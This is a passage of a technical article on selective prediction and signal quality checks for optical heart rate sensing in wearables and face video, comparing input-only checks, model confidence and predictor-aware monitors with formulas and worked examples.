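# Input quality checks and model confidence as ways for a system to recognize when it will fail

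## How a system can decide not to answer

In selective prediction, a system that measures or predicts leaves some inputs unanswered so that the answers it gives contain fewer errors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on the idea in machine learning back to 1970, and medical devices use it every day. The hard part is choosing which inputs to leave unanswered, because the system has to estimate its risk of error without knowing the true answer.

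During a workout, the Apple Watch tries to produce a heart rate reading every five seconds, but leaves a gap when the sensor signals are too poor to support one. This design puts accuracy ahead of availability (Apple, 2024). Over 1,260 hours of running in all conditions, the watch reported a heart rate 88% of the time. Of the published readings, 88% fell within 5 beats per minute (bpm) of a chest strap and 94% within 10, so about one in eight was more than 5 bpm off despite the withheld readings. Results were better for treadmill runs in the laboratory, where readings were available 97% of the time and 96% of them were within 5 bpm.

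### What the sensor measures

The watch measures the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG), which detects small changes in how skin absorbs or reflects light. A light-emitting diode on the back of the watch shines into the wrist, and a photodiode beside it measures the light that returns. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the tissue, which absorbs more light, so less returns until the level recovers before the next beat. *Wearable Photoplethysmography for Cardiovascular Monitoring* (Charlton, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022) describes the signal as a baseline with a pulsating part that mostly follows the volume of arterial blood. The pulsating part may be only about a millivolt. An algorithm takes a short stretch of this signal, called a window, and either times the peaks or finds the strongest repeating frequency. A frequency of 1.25 cycles per second means 75 bpm.

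Running interferes with heart rate sensing at the wrist. Arm swing shifts the sensor against the skin and moves the blood in the veins, which carries no pulse and, according to Apple, makes up roughly 70% of the blood in the wrist. A runner's movements also repeat at about the same rate as a heartbeat. *CITRUS* (Wang, 2026), a thesis on heart rate sensing from a ring, explains that motion artifacts overlap the pulse's frequencies and can be stronger than the pulse. An algorithm that picks the strongest frequency may then return a steady, plausible value that is actually the runner's step rate. It may also pick a multiple of the true rate, such as 143.5 bpm when the heart is beating at about 72.

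A loose band lets the sensor lift away from the skin, which breaks the optical path and lets in sunlight or the flicker of indoor lamps. The sensor may also receive too little light back from the skin. Cold narrows the blood vessels, so less blood pulses under the sensor, and the ink of some tattoos can block the light altogether, according to Apple's support page. Melanin absorbs green light strongly, and the watch compensates by brightening its lights and making the photodiode more sensitive. A camera can also record PPG from a distance, usually from the face (remote photoplethysmography, or rPPG), but a dim room weakens the signal.

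A useful check has to judge each window rather than refuse to answer during certain activities, because studies disagree about which activities are hard. Apple's figures are better for cycling than for running, and *Accuracy of heart rate measurement using AirPods Pro 3* cites an earlier comparison of seven wrist devices that found the same order. But in *Reliability and Accuracy of the Fitbit Charge 4 Photoplethysmography Heart Rate Sensor*, a test outside the laboratory, running had the lowest error, while cycling, soccer and badminton produced more artifacts.

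### Coverage, selective risk and the threshold

A selective predictor combines a predictor $f$, which turns an input $x$ into an answer, with a score $g$ and a threshold $\tau$. A higher score means the answer looks safer to give. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024), the system returns $f(x)$ when $g(x)\ge\tau$ and abstains otherwise.

Two numbers describe how well the combination works. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system gives an answer. Selective risk is the average error on those inputs alone. With $Y$ for the truth and $\ell$ for a loss function that measures how bad an answer is,

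$$\text{coverage}=P\big(g(X)\ge\tau\big),\qquad \text{selective risk}=E\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\,\big|\,g(X)\ge\tau\big].$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used these two quantities to describe deep networks and plotted one against the other as a risk-coverage curve. The choice of loss can greatly change the selective risk. If a reading counts as an error when it is more than 5 bpm off, Apple's outdoor running figures amount to a coverage of 88% and a selective risk of 12%. With a tolerance of 10 bpm, the selective risk of the same readings is 6%.

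Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the score ranks inputs well. On windows with motion (squats, striding, head shaking), Wang's ring had an average error of 10.8 bpm when it answered everything and 6.2 bpm when it answered only the half with the highest confidence. The lower figure is still more than twice the system's average error on wearers who didn't move. Wang's system can also hold the last trusted value, an option the formula leaves out. To the wearer, this old value looks like a fresh measurement.

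A better predictor can also lower the risk without making the system abstain more often. When Apple ran two versions of its background algorithm on the same recordings, both published 12 readings an hour, but the share within 5 bpm rose from 72% with the older version to 89% with the newer one.

Designers can fix a target risk and look for the highest coverage that meets it, or fix a target coverage and minimise the risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both problems. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes how to meet a target coverage by computing the scores on held-out data (data not used in training) and setting the threshold at a percentile of those scores. For a target coverage of 74%, the threshold is the 26th percentile. The right target depends on the job, since, as Charlton and colleagues point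 out, a signal too rough for studying the shape of the pulse wave may be good enough for counting beats.

All of this relies on the held-out data resembling what comes later. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. A new sensor, a cold winter or a different group of patients can cause one. Wang warns that a threshold tuned on one device may not transfer to another, because signal quality and the spread of the scores both change.

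Some scores are meant to be read as probabilities. Such a score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 900 of a thousand readings given 90% confidence are correct. Hendrickx and colleagues note that for abstention, a score often only needs to put inputs in the right order, so a crude scale from 0 to 3 can be enough. But when many people or devices share one threshold, a given score needs to mean the same risk for all of them. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) makes calibration among the accepted answers a goal in its own right.

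### Where the score comes from

The formulas leave open what the score may depend on, and most of the disagreement is about that.

An input-only check tests the input without using the predictor's outputs or internal states. Apple's watch uses a very simple one, publishing background readings only when its accelerometer shows that the wearer is still. Samsung's heart rate software has a status code, −3, for when nobody is wearing the watch. Signal quality indices, which are numbers computed from a physiological signal to rate how usable it is, are also input-only checks.

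Self-reported confidence comes from the predictor itself. It may be the probability a classifier assigns to its chosen class, a predicted variance, the disagreement among the models in an ensemble, or a probability stated in words.

A predictor-aware check is separate from the predictor but uses its behaviour, internal states or past errors. Islambouli, Sareban and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Real-Time Warning System for Detecting Inaccuracies in Photoplethysmography-Based Heart Rate*, built one for commercial devices, which usually don't tell users when a reading may be wrong. Their small neural network takes the last ten seconds of heart rates reported by the device, without using the optical signal, and estimates how far they are from the true values. It learned to do this from electrocardiograms of 25 people and was tested on seven others. With the alarm set at errors above 20 bpm,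 86% of warnings were correct for a Polar sensor and 84% for a Garmin watch. The paper describes these figures as the share of bad readings detected, but its formula divides correct warnings by all warnings, so they don't show how many bad readings the system missed.

Hendrickx and colleagues classify methods by architecture instead. A *separated* rejector shares no information with the predictor, a *dependent* one uses the predictor's output or properties, and an *integrated* one is part of the same model, with refusal as one more possible output. The dependent group includes both self-reported confidence and outside monitors like the one for Polar and Garmin devices. Distinguishing these two is useful because an outside monitor can learn from mistakes that the predictor's own confidence doesn't reflect.

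In this literature, "separate" can refer to a check's inputs, its training, or its authority to stop an answer, and a check may be separate in some of these senses but not others. The check in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) reads only features of a series' recent history and can refuse before the forecasting model runs, so its inputs and authority are separate. But the researchers fitted it to the forecaster's past errors, which makes it a predictor-aware check. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a similar design by Asif and Minhas, in which two networks learn together under a shared loss and then operate independently.

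Whether a check has the authority to withhold an answer gets less attention than it should. The monitor of Islambouli and colleagues puts a green, yellow or orange label beside the heart rate but leaves the heart rate on the screen. Android's *Sensor types*, the specification for sensors on Android devices, attaches a status to every heart rate and leaves it to the application to act on it. Apple's stillness requirement does withhold the answer, since a moving wearer gets no background reading. Within a system, a check can also lose this authority if designers average an input-only check with the predictor's confidence, because a high enough confidence can cancel the warning.

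### A worked example

Suppose a heart rate monitor processes 1,000 windows, and motion or poor contact has corrupted 200 of them. The predictor is wrong on half of the corrupted windows and on 2.5% of the clean ones. It therefore gives 120 wrong answers, 100 on corrupted windows and 20 on clean ones.

Adding an input-only check that rejects 90% of corrupted windows and 10% of clean ones leaves 20 corrupted windows, which yield 10 errors, and 720 clean windows, which yield 18. The system then gives 740 answers, and 28 of them are wrong.

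| | Answers given | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 100% |
| Imperfect input-only check | 740 | 28 | 3.8% | 74% |
| Perfect input-only check | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 80% |
| Perfect knowledge of the predictor's errors | 880 | 0 | 0% | 88% |

If the imperfect check is no more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one among windows of the same type, it removes 92 errors, but it also removes 168 answers that would have been right.

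Even a perfect input-only check, which rejects every corrupted window and no clean one, leaves 20 errors in 800 answers. The predictor makes those errors on clean signals, so judging signal quality better won't find them. The check also rejects 100 corrupted windows that the predictor got right. To improve on either count, the score needs some information about the predictor.

In the same example, a distribution shift can nearly double the selective risk without any change to the predictor or the check. If the wearer leaves the desk for a trail and half of the windows are now corrupted, the system gives 500 answers and about 36 are wrong, a selective risk of 7.3%. This is a mild case because the check still catches 90% of the corrupted windows, which it might not do on an unfamiliar sensor.

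### What divides the three approaches

Advocates of input-only checks hold that a system should judge its input independently of the predictor, because a ruined signal cannot support an answer, however confident the predictor is. Those who rely on self-reported confidence consider it the best guide, because it concerns the answer itself and can be low even when the signal is clean. Advocates of predictor-aware checks argue that the system should judge whether this particular predictor can handle this input, and that the predictor's record of errors can help it do so.

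The choice of check depends largely on which one still works under new conditions. Inácio and colleagues argue that scores derived from forecasts are tied to the data the forecaster was trained on. On monthly tourism series, using their check to refuse 40% of forecasts cut one model's average error from 0.307 to 0.226 on a standard percentage scale, while refusing those with the widest prediction intervals raised it to 0.343. Two things weaken the comparison. Their check had first adapted to earlier data from the same series, and without that adaptation it ranked errors less well than on its original data. The intervals were also based on the forecaster's recent errors, so the result is only indirect evidence about confidence that a network computes internally.

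The approaches also miss different errors. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a rejector that shares nothing with the predictor is typically useful only for novelty, meaning inputs unlike the training data. It does poorly on ambiguity, where the input looks ordinary but the predictor cannot recover the right answer from it. Confidence scores do poorly on novelty. In *Skin tone, Confidence, and Data Quality of Heart Rate Sensing*, Ray, Liaqat and colleagues (2021) found that some of the seven smartwatches they tested, released between 2014 and 2019, reported a heart rate with top confidence while nobody was wearing them.

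A system can also refuse to answer more often for some groups of people than for others. In the same tests, four of the seven watches gave top-confidence readings less often for the darkest skin tone, a drop of almost half or more, although the readings were no less accurate. A researcher who kept only top-confidence data would lose much of these wearers' data without gaining accuracy. Only two participants were in this group, and for two of the four watches only one of them supplied data, so the result shows that this kind of harm can occur but not how common it is.

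The least settled question is whether the comparison applies to language models. A garbled or truncated prompt resembles a corrupted window, and an input-only check could plausibly catch it. But a well-formed question about something the model never learned is closer to the clean windows on which the 20 errors occurred, and a check of text quality alone would miss it.

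## Checking the signal separately in wearable sensors

The case for input-only checks is strongest in wearable sensors, because engineers know a lot about the signal before they choose a heart rate algorithm. Hearts beat within a limited range of rates. Over ten seconds, each pulse usually looks much like the next, rising quickly to its peak and falling more slowly. A designer can turn these facts into a short calculation that rates the quality of a signal segment without using any heart rate algorithm.

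Such a check is easy to inspect. If it rejects a window because two peaks were four seconds apart, an engineer can find the gap in the trace. It is also easy to reuse. *Signal Quality Indices* (Charlton, 2021) provides public code for rating pulse signals and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which anyone can run before a different algorithm. Finally, the check stays the same when a manufacturer retrains the predictor, while a threshold on the predictor's confidence may need to be reset because retraining can change how confident it is on noise.

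*A Survey of Photoplethysmography and Imaging Photoplethysmography Quality Assessment Methods* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of signal quality. Metrological quality is how faithfully the signal follows the changing volume of blood in the tissue. Physiological quality is how well the signal suits its purpose, which depends on the wearer's body and on the algorithm that will use the signal. If the wearer has an irregular heartbeat, even a perfect sensor may deliver a faithful signal that is unsuitable for estimating pulse rate. A check that uses only the input can try to measure metrological quality, but it can't directly measure physiological quality.

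People who design signal checks also have to make choices about physiology. Researchers still don't agree on exactly where the PPG signal comes from, according to *The 2023 wearable photoplethysmography roadmap* (Charlton, Allen and colleagues, 2023). Published limits on plausible heart rates also differ. Charlton and colleagues set the minimum at 30 bpm, while two of the indices described below set it at 40 and 60 bpm.

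### How the main indices work

In the formulas below, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the raw samples in a window and $y$ is the signal after filtering.

Makers of pulse oximeters such as Philips and Masimo use the perfusion index, which compares the size of the pulse with the steady light level underneath it. Elgendi (2016), in *Optimal Signal Quality Index for Photoplethysmogram Signals*, computes it as

$$P=\frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{|\bar x|}\times 100,$$

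where $\bar x$ is the mean of the raw signal. A pulse of 10 millivolts on a steady level of 1 volt gives an index of 1. Cold fingers shrink the pulse and lower the index. But arm movement also makes the signal rise and fall, so a badly corrupted window can get a high index.

Skewness measures how lopsided the sample values are:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3,$$

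with $\mu$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A clean pulse wave spends a short time near its peak and much longer near its floor. The few high values lie far from the mean, and cubing makes them count heavily, so $S$ comes out positive. Noise that spreads evenly around the mean pulls $S$ towards zero. The sign depends on which way up the device stores the trace. Less light returns to a watch when more blood arrives, so if the software doesn't flip the signal, a good pulse has negative skewness.

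A spectral power ratio asks how much of the signal's energy lies at frequencies where a pulse should be. Elgendi's version is

$$R_{\text{power}}=\frac{\text{power between 1 and 2.25 Hz}}{\text{power between 0 and 8 Hz}}.$$

The band corresponds to 60 to 135 bpm. Slow drift and fast electrical noise fall outside it and lower the ratio, but so does a good pulse at 50 bpm, because its main frequency is 0.83 Hz. Walking at two steps a second produces motion at 2 Hz, which is inside the band and raises the ratio. *Robust heart rate estimation from multiple asynchronous noisy sources* (Li, Mark and Clifford, 2007) addresses a similar problem with an ECG index that rates the spectrum as good only if the share of power in the heartbeat band is between 0.5 and 0.8. The upper limit is there because a very high share often means that a moving electrode has produced spikes resembling heartbeats.

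Agreement between two beat detectors is a less direct measure. Different detectors tend to fail on different kinds of noise, so if they mark the same beats, the beats are probably real. Li and colleagues count the beats that both detectors place within 150 milliseconds of each other in a ten-second window, and divide by all the beats that either one found:

$$B=\frac{N_{\text{both}}}{N_1+N_2-N_{\text{both}}}.$$

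If one detector finds 12 beats, the other finds 15 and they share 11, then $B=11/16$, or 0.69. Elgendi's PPG version divides by only the first detector's beat count, which gives 11/12, or 0.92, for the same window. A threshold chosen for one version therefore doesn't suit the other.

Template matching checks whether the pulses in a window resemble each other. The algorithm cuts the window into single pulses $p_1,\dots,p_K$, lines them up and averages them into a template $t$. It then correlates each pulse with the template and takes the mean:

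$$t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k,\qquad T=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{corr}(p_k,t).$$

A value near 1 means that all the pulses have nearly the same shape. The 2022 survey lists many variants. Some use only the previous pulse as the template, and others stretch or compress the pulses in time before comparing them, so that a small change in heart rate doesn't count as a change in shape.

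### The rules of Orphanidou and colleagues

Orphanidou and colleagues combined template matching with limits on heart rate and beat spacing, to judge whether a recording from a wearable sensor can support a reliable heart rate. A beat detector marks the peaks in a ten-second window, and the window has to pass four tests:

1. The heart rate lies between 40 and 180 bpm.
2. No two neighbouring peaks are more than 3 seconds apart.
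3. The longest interval between beats is less than 2.2 times the shortest.
4. The average correlation with the template is at least 0.86 for PPG, or 0.66 for an ECG.

The second and third limits allow for one missed beat. At 40 bpm, beats come 1.5 seconds apart, so missing one leaves a gap of 3 seconds. At any steady rate, a single missed beat doubles one interval, which gives a ratio of about 2 and passes. Two missed beats in a row give a ratio of 3 and fail.

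The first three tests take little compute and remove windows in which the detected beats are very unlikely to all be heartbeats. The fourth catches noise that happens to produce plausible spacing. But its template is averaged from the same window, so an artifact that repeats regularly will match it. A steady arm swing at 160 movements a minute passes the first three tests and may well pass the fourth. The tests can also reject real heartbeats when the rhythm is irregular. Zhao, Lahdenoja and colleagues, in *Assessing the impact of signal quality on heart rate detection*, warn that atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, can make it hard to tell a poor signal from one that reflects disease.

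An input-only check that uses these rules can still depend on the predictor, because both the rules and a heart rate algorithm that counts beats need a beat detector. If they share one, the check uses part of the predictor's output, and any beat the detector misses is missing from both. Designers who want to keep the two separate have to give the check its own detector.

### Elgendi's comparison of eight indices

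Elgendi compared the perfusion index, skewness, the power ratio and detector agreement with four other indices: kurtosis (how heavy the tails of the sample values are), entropy, zero-crossing rate and a signal-to-noise ratio. The data came from 40 healthy emergency responders who worked in sealed protective suits in tropical heat. They sat still for 20 seconds with a sensor on a finger, once before exercise and three times after. Elgendi then joined random 20-second pieces, often from different people, into 106 one-minute recordings.

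Two annotators sorted the recordings by eye. A recording was *excellent* if both main waves of the pulse stood out, *acceptable* if they didn't but the heart rate could still be read, and *unfit* if even the heart rate couldn't be read. The annotators agreed on 70 of the 106 recordings. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48. A third expert settled the differences, leaving 36 excellent, 52 acceptable and 18 unfit recordings. The two annotators had agreed that 34 recordings were unfit, so at least 16 of those labels must have been changed despite their agreement.

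For each index, Elgendi trained four simple classifiers to pick out the excellent recordings, testing each time on a recording left out of training. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of excellent recordings found with the share of recordings classified as excellent that actually were. The last row, added for comparison, is calculated from the label counts.

| | Excellent vs acceptable | Excellent vs all others | Excellent vs unfit |
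|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness | 77.6 | 74.7 | 85.8 |
| Agreement of two beat detectors | 63.1 | 58.9 | 78.3 |
| Perfusion index | 52.6 | 51.6 | 76.1 |
| Spectral power ratio | 38.6 | 47.4 | 76.5 |
| Calling every recording excellent | 58.1 | 50.7 | 80.0 |

Skewness did best in every comparison and also on each annotator's own labels. The perfusion index, which Elgendi describes as the industry's gold standard, did about as well as calling every recording excellent, or worse. Elgendi's abstract gives other figures for skewness (86.0%, 87.2% and 79.1%), but they aren't comparable with the table because they are based on window lengths tuned on the same recordings and count the poorer recordings as the ones to be detected.

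A heart rate monitor mainly has to separate acceptable recordings from unfit ones, because the heart rate can't be read from an unfit recording. Elgendi didn't test that pair. The average skewness was 0.11 for excellent recordings, −0.17 for acceptable ones and −0.16 for unfit ones, so skewness may do little to separate the last two. The published results for the tuned version, with a threshold of about zero, imply that 43 of the 52 acceptable recordings fell on the wrong side, so a monitor using that threshold would have discarded most of the rough but usable recordings.

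The comparison is therefore good evidence that skewness detects a well-shaped pulse in people sitting still. It says little about running or cycling.

### Rejecting a window or giving it less weight

Most systems use an index to reject windows that score below a threshold. The alternative is to keep poor windows but give them less weight, so that windows scoring 0.49 and 0.51 are treated similarly.

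Li and colleagues did this for heart rate in intensive care, using ECGs and blood pressure measured inside an artery. Their method builds on the Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new measurement. The filter assumes that the heart rate stays about the same from one moment to the next, with a small random drift of variance $Q$. If the last estimate was $\hat h_{k-1}$ and the new measurement is $z_k$, the update is

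$$\hat h_k=\hat h_{k-1}+K_k\,(z_k-\hat h_{k-1}),\qquad K_k=\frac{P_k}{P_k+R}.$$

$P_k$ is the uncertainty of the running estimate and $R$ is the assumed noise in the measurement. The gain $K_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the new value. In an ordinary Kalman filter $R$ is often fixed. Li and colleagues make it depend on a signal quality index $s$, which runs from 0 to 1:

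$$R\;\to\;R\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{s^2}-1\right).$$

With a perfect signal, $s=1$ and $R$ doesn't change. As $s$ falls, $R$ grows very quickly and the gain shrinks. Suppose the filter has settled with the paper's starting values ($Q=0.1$ and $R=1$), the estimate is 70 bpm and a reading of 100 comes in. At $s=1$, the gain is about 0.27 and the estimate rises to 78. At $s=0.7$, the assumed noise nearly triples and the estimate rises only to 73.5. At $s=0.5$, the assumed noise is 20 times its value at $s=1$, and the estimate rises only to 70.5. Below 0.5, the filter ignores the reading.

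The researchers chose that cut-off by trial and error. Their error curve pointed to 0.7, but a limit that high would have stopped the filter from following some real changes in heart rate.

A second step combines the two sensors. Each has its own filter, and for each one the method divides the surprise in the latest reading, $r=z_k-\hat h_{k-1}$, by the quality index. With $\sigma_i=r_i/s_i$, the final estimate is

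$$\hat h=\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}\,\hat h_1+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}\,\hat h_2.$$

If the heart rate from the ECG jumps by 30 bpm with a signal quality of 0.5, while the heart rate from the pressure signal changes by 3 bpm with a quality of 1, the ECG gets about 0.25% of the weight. If both rates jump together and both signals are good, they keep similar weights and the system follows the change.

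To test the method, Li and colleagues took 6,084 hours of clean recordings from 437 patients and added noise to the ECG in every other five-minute period. The table shows the results for noise from moving electrodes, the kind that looks most like a heartbeat. A lower signal-to-noise ratio means more noise.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Average quality index | Error without the index (bpm) | Error with the index (bpm) |
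|---|---|---|---|
| 24 dB | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 dB | 0.79 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 dB | 0.44 | 27.7 | 3.8 |
| 0 dB | 0.13 | 50.5 | 2.9 |
| −6 dB | 0.04 | 53.4 | 2.6 |

The index removed most of the error. It worked least well at 6 dB, not at the highest noise level, probably because some windows still got a passing score under moderate noise, while very few did under extreme noise. With the blood pressure signal added, the error stayed near 1 bpm throughout, but the pressure signal was clean in that test.

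Some features of the study design favor the method. The researchers used their own indices to select the clean recordings, requiring a score of at least 0.95, and treated their own filter's output on those recordings as the true heart rate. The selected patients also had fairly steady heart rates, with an average range of 13 bpm per recording, so holding an old value through five minutes of bad signal added little error.

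A second, more convincing test used 2,584 real intensive-care alarms for very slow or very fast heart rates, which human reviewers had already sorted into true and false. The combined method rarely suppressed a real emergency, following the heart rate correctly in 500 of 506 true slow-rate alarms and 1,443 of 1,444 true fast-rate alarms. When the alarm was false, it avoided the artifact in 167 of 201 slow-rate cases but only 281 of 433 fast-rate cases, so it still followed about a third of the false fast rates.

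Weighting has a drawback that these error figures don't reflect. The filter always returns a number, so its coverage is 100% even when every sensor has failed and the estimate is based on old readings. A designer who wants the system to abstain still needs a threshold on either the index or the filter's growing uncertainty.

### Classifiers that learn what quality looks like

Hand-written rules need limits set by hand, and according to the 2022 survey, a new device or measuring situation may require another statistical study to reset them. A classifier instead learns the boundary between good and bad signal from labeled examples, so the boundary depends on where the labels come from.

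Many classifiers learn from human labels. For *Lightweight ResNet-Based Deep Learning for Photoplethysmography Signal Quality Assessment* (2025), Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues used a wrist sensor to record 48 hospital patients, 14 of whom had atrial fibrillation. Two experts with cardiology training marked good and bad stretches of the signal by eye and settled their differences by discussion. A 30-second segment counted as good if more than 80% of it was marked good. The researchers trained small neural networks on 41 patients and tested them on the other seven. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random good segment scores higher than a random bad one, was about 0.96. On 14 intensive-care recordings from another source, the AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the network's design and which versions of the signal it received. The networks have about 60,000 parameters,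 which makes them small enough for a watch.

Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. A cheaper method uses software to compute heart rate from both the pulse signal and a simultaneous ECG, and labels the segment good if the two values are close. No one has to look at the traces, and the label is based on heart rate, which is what the user wants to know.

But that label depends on the algorithm that produced the heart rate. A different algorithm might have estimated the heart rate correctly from the same segment, which would then have been labeled "good". A classifier trained on these labels learns the errors of one particular algorithm, so it is a predictor-aware check. It also loses the main advantage of an input-only check, because the labels may go out of date when the manufacturer changes the algorithm.

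Syversen, Zhang and Jayne (2025), in *A Framework for Task-Specific Signal Quality Assessment*, deliberately accept this dependence. They use a beat detector to label ten-second ECG segments for heart rate estimation. They argue that general-purpose indices don't account for what each task requires. Estimating heart rate mostly requires the tall spike of each beat, whereas detecting an abnormal rhythm may also require the smaller waves around it.

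Some methods don't need labels for individual segments. The 2022 survey describes a network by Azar and colleagues that learns to compress and reconstruct clean pulse signals. It was not trained on noisy signals, so it reconstructs corrupted segments badly, and a large reconstruction error marks a segment as poor. Someone still has to supply the clean signals. Other researchers group unlabelled windows by similarity and assume the densest group is the good one, which is reasonable only if most of the recording is clean.

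*QualityFM* (Guo, Chen and Ferrario, 2025) trains a model on more than 21 million 30-second signal segments from operating rooms and intensive care. The method pairs segments from the same patient that are within five minutes of each other but differ in quality. One network processes the better segment, and a second learns to produce a matching internal description from the worse one. Computed quality indices, rather than human labels, determine which segment is better, so any quality problems they miss can affect the training. Guo and colleagues then adapted the model to recognise false alarms, detect atrial fibrillation and estimate blood pressure. These tests measure how well the model predicts from difficult signals, not how well it would decide when another predictor should abstain.

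### Why matching human labels is not enough

A quality check that agrees perfectly with expert labels reproduces the experts' judgement of how a signal looks. Those labels don't record which signals the predictor gets wrong, so agreement with them doesn't show whether the check removes errors.

Suppose experts call 300 of 1,000 windows bad, and a check rejects exactly those 300. The predictor makes 100 errors across all 1,000 windows. If all the errors fall in the bad windows, the check lowers the selective risk from 10% to zero. If only 30 do, the remaining 700 answers contain 70 errors, so the selective risk is still 10% even though the check has reduced coverage to 70%. The check agrees perfectly with the experts in both cases. Zhao, Kaisti and colleagues report how well their networks match the experts but give no heart rate errors, so we can't tell from their results whether their checks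 lower the selective risk.

Studies that compare an index directly with measurement error find much weaker relationships than the label scores suggest. In *Assessing Signal Quality Impact on Pulse Rate Variability Accuracy from Photoplethysmography*, Wadhwani, Armañac and colleagues (2025) recorded PPG and ECG together in 120 people at rest and under stress, and computed four indices for 1,046 five-minute segments. They compared each index with the error in a measure of how much the time between heartbeats changes from one beat to the next. Better scores went with smaller errors, but each index accounted for only 1.9% to 3.6% of the variation in error. The perfusion index had the strongest link, ahead of skewness, which reverses Elgendi's order. It was also the only index still related to the error among segments with quality scores above 80%.

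These figures probably understate what an index can do for heart rate, because variation between beats is more sensitive to small timing errors than the average rate is. Wadhwani and colleagues also summarised each segment by the median of its thirty ten-second windows, which hides a short burst of noise. Their study and Elgendi's disagree about both how useful skewness is and which values indicate a good signal. Elgendi treats higher values as better, while Wadhwani and colleagues describe values near zero as typical of a good signal and give the best score to the dataset's median.

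A fairer test of a check measures both selective risk and coverage. Charlton, Behar and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerometry-Guided Inter-Beat-Interval Assessment from Wrist Photoplethysmography*, ran such a test on a check that doesn't look at the pulse signal at all. It measures movement with the accelerometer in a wristband. For each five-second window it computes the total acceleration $a_i$ at every sample and takes the average distance from the mean:

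$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i-\bar a|.$$

The researchers used two public datasets, each with 15 people, and counted an interval between beats as correct if the heart rate it implied was within 5 bpm of the ECG's. Overall, 59% of the sensor's intervals were correct, ranging from 94% during meditation to 17% on stairs. Keeping only windows with $M$ below 12.9 thousandths of the acceleration of gravity brought the average error under 5 bpm and left 44% of the data. A stricter limit lowered the error further but kept less data. The researchers chose the threshold using the same recordings they tested it on, so a new group of wearers might need a different one.

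The check performed worst when people were under mental stress. They moved little enough for 53% of their data to pass, yet the average error in the accepted data was above 5 bpm. Stress may disturb the pulse signal in ways unrelated to movement, or movements below the threshold may disturb it more than expected. Charlton and colleagues suggest pairing the accelerometer with an index computed from the pulse signal, and leave for future work the question of whether the pair does better than either alone.

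## Checking the signal separately in camera-based monitoring

Studies of contact sensors leave some doubt about how much a signal quality index lowers measurement error. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) from face video allows a better-controlled test, because researchers can run many extraction methods on the same video and see whether an index gives the accurate ones higher scores.

### From face video to a pulse signal

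Software finds the face in each frame and selects a patch of skin, often the forehead or the middle of the face. It averages the green value of all the pixels in the patch, which gives one number per frame. Averaging is essential because a heartbeat changes each pixel by less than the camera's noise does, and the noise in different pixels mostly cancels out. At 30 frames per second, a ten-second window becomes a series of 300 numbers. A filter removes changes that are too slow or too fast to be heartbeats, and an algorithm looks for the strongest frequency, as one does in a watch.

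This method, GREEN, is the simplest of the seven compared in *Quality and Similarity Indicators for Video-Based Heart Rate and Respiratory Rate Fusion* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Three others (CHROM, POS and OMIT) combine the red, green and blue values. A head movement or a flickering lamp tends to brighten or darken all three colours together, while a heartbeat affects green the most, so the right combination cancels much of the disturbance and keeps the pulse. The other three are neural networks that learn to turn face video into a pulse signal.

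A camera's signal is weaker than a watch's for several reasons. A watch holds its own lamp and sensor against the skin, while a camera usually depends on the light in the room. Some of that light bounces off the surface of the skin without reaching any blood, and green light reaches only the capillaries in the top millimetre or so, according to *Automated Signal Quality Assessment for rPPG* (van Putten et al., 2025). Movement changes how the light falls on the face, and video compression can erase the faint colour changes.

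### What a check can test

The earliest point for a check is the video itself. Fallet, Schoenenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Imaging Photoplethysmography*, measure how much the patch of skin changes from one frame to the next:

$$D[n]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big|p_k[n]-p_k[n-1]\big|,$$

where $p_k[n]$ is the green value of pixel $k$ in frame $n$, and $N$ is the number of pixels. A turn of the head, a hand in front of the face or a change in the lighting makes $D$ jump. The software flags a frame if $D$ is at least five times its median over the last 50 samples, or 2.5 seconds at the camera's 20 frames per second. For the simpler extraction methods, a flag marks the next five seconds as bad. POS and a similar method resist movement better, so for them the software also requires the size of the extracted signal to have grown by more than 60%.

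Comparing $D$ with its recent values lets the same rule work at different noise levels. But continuous movement raises the median and may stop triggering the flag, and a slow turn of the head may never trigger it. Fallet and colleagues leave smoother movements and changing light for later tests. In *Enhancing Trust, Quality and Robustness in Remote Video-Based Pulse Measurement*, Kateri (2025) examines a wider range of video problems, including blur, compression, low resolution and covered skin, and builds quality scores from them.

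Other checks test the extracted signal. The most common is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *rPPG-VQA*, compute it as

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{power within 0.1 Hz of } f \text{ or } 2f}{\text{all other power between 0.75 and 2.5 Hz}},$$

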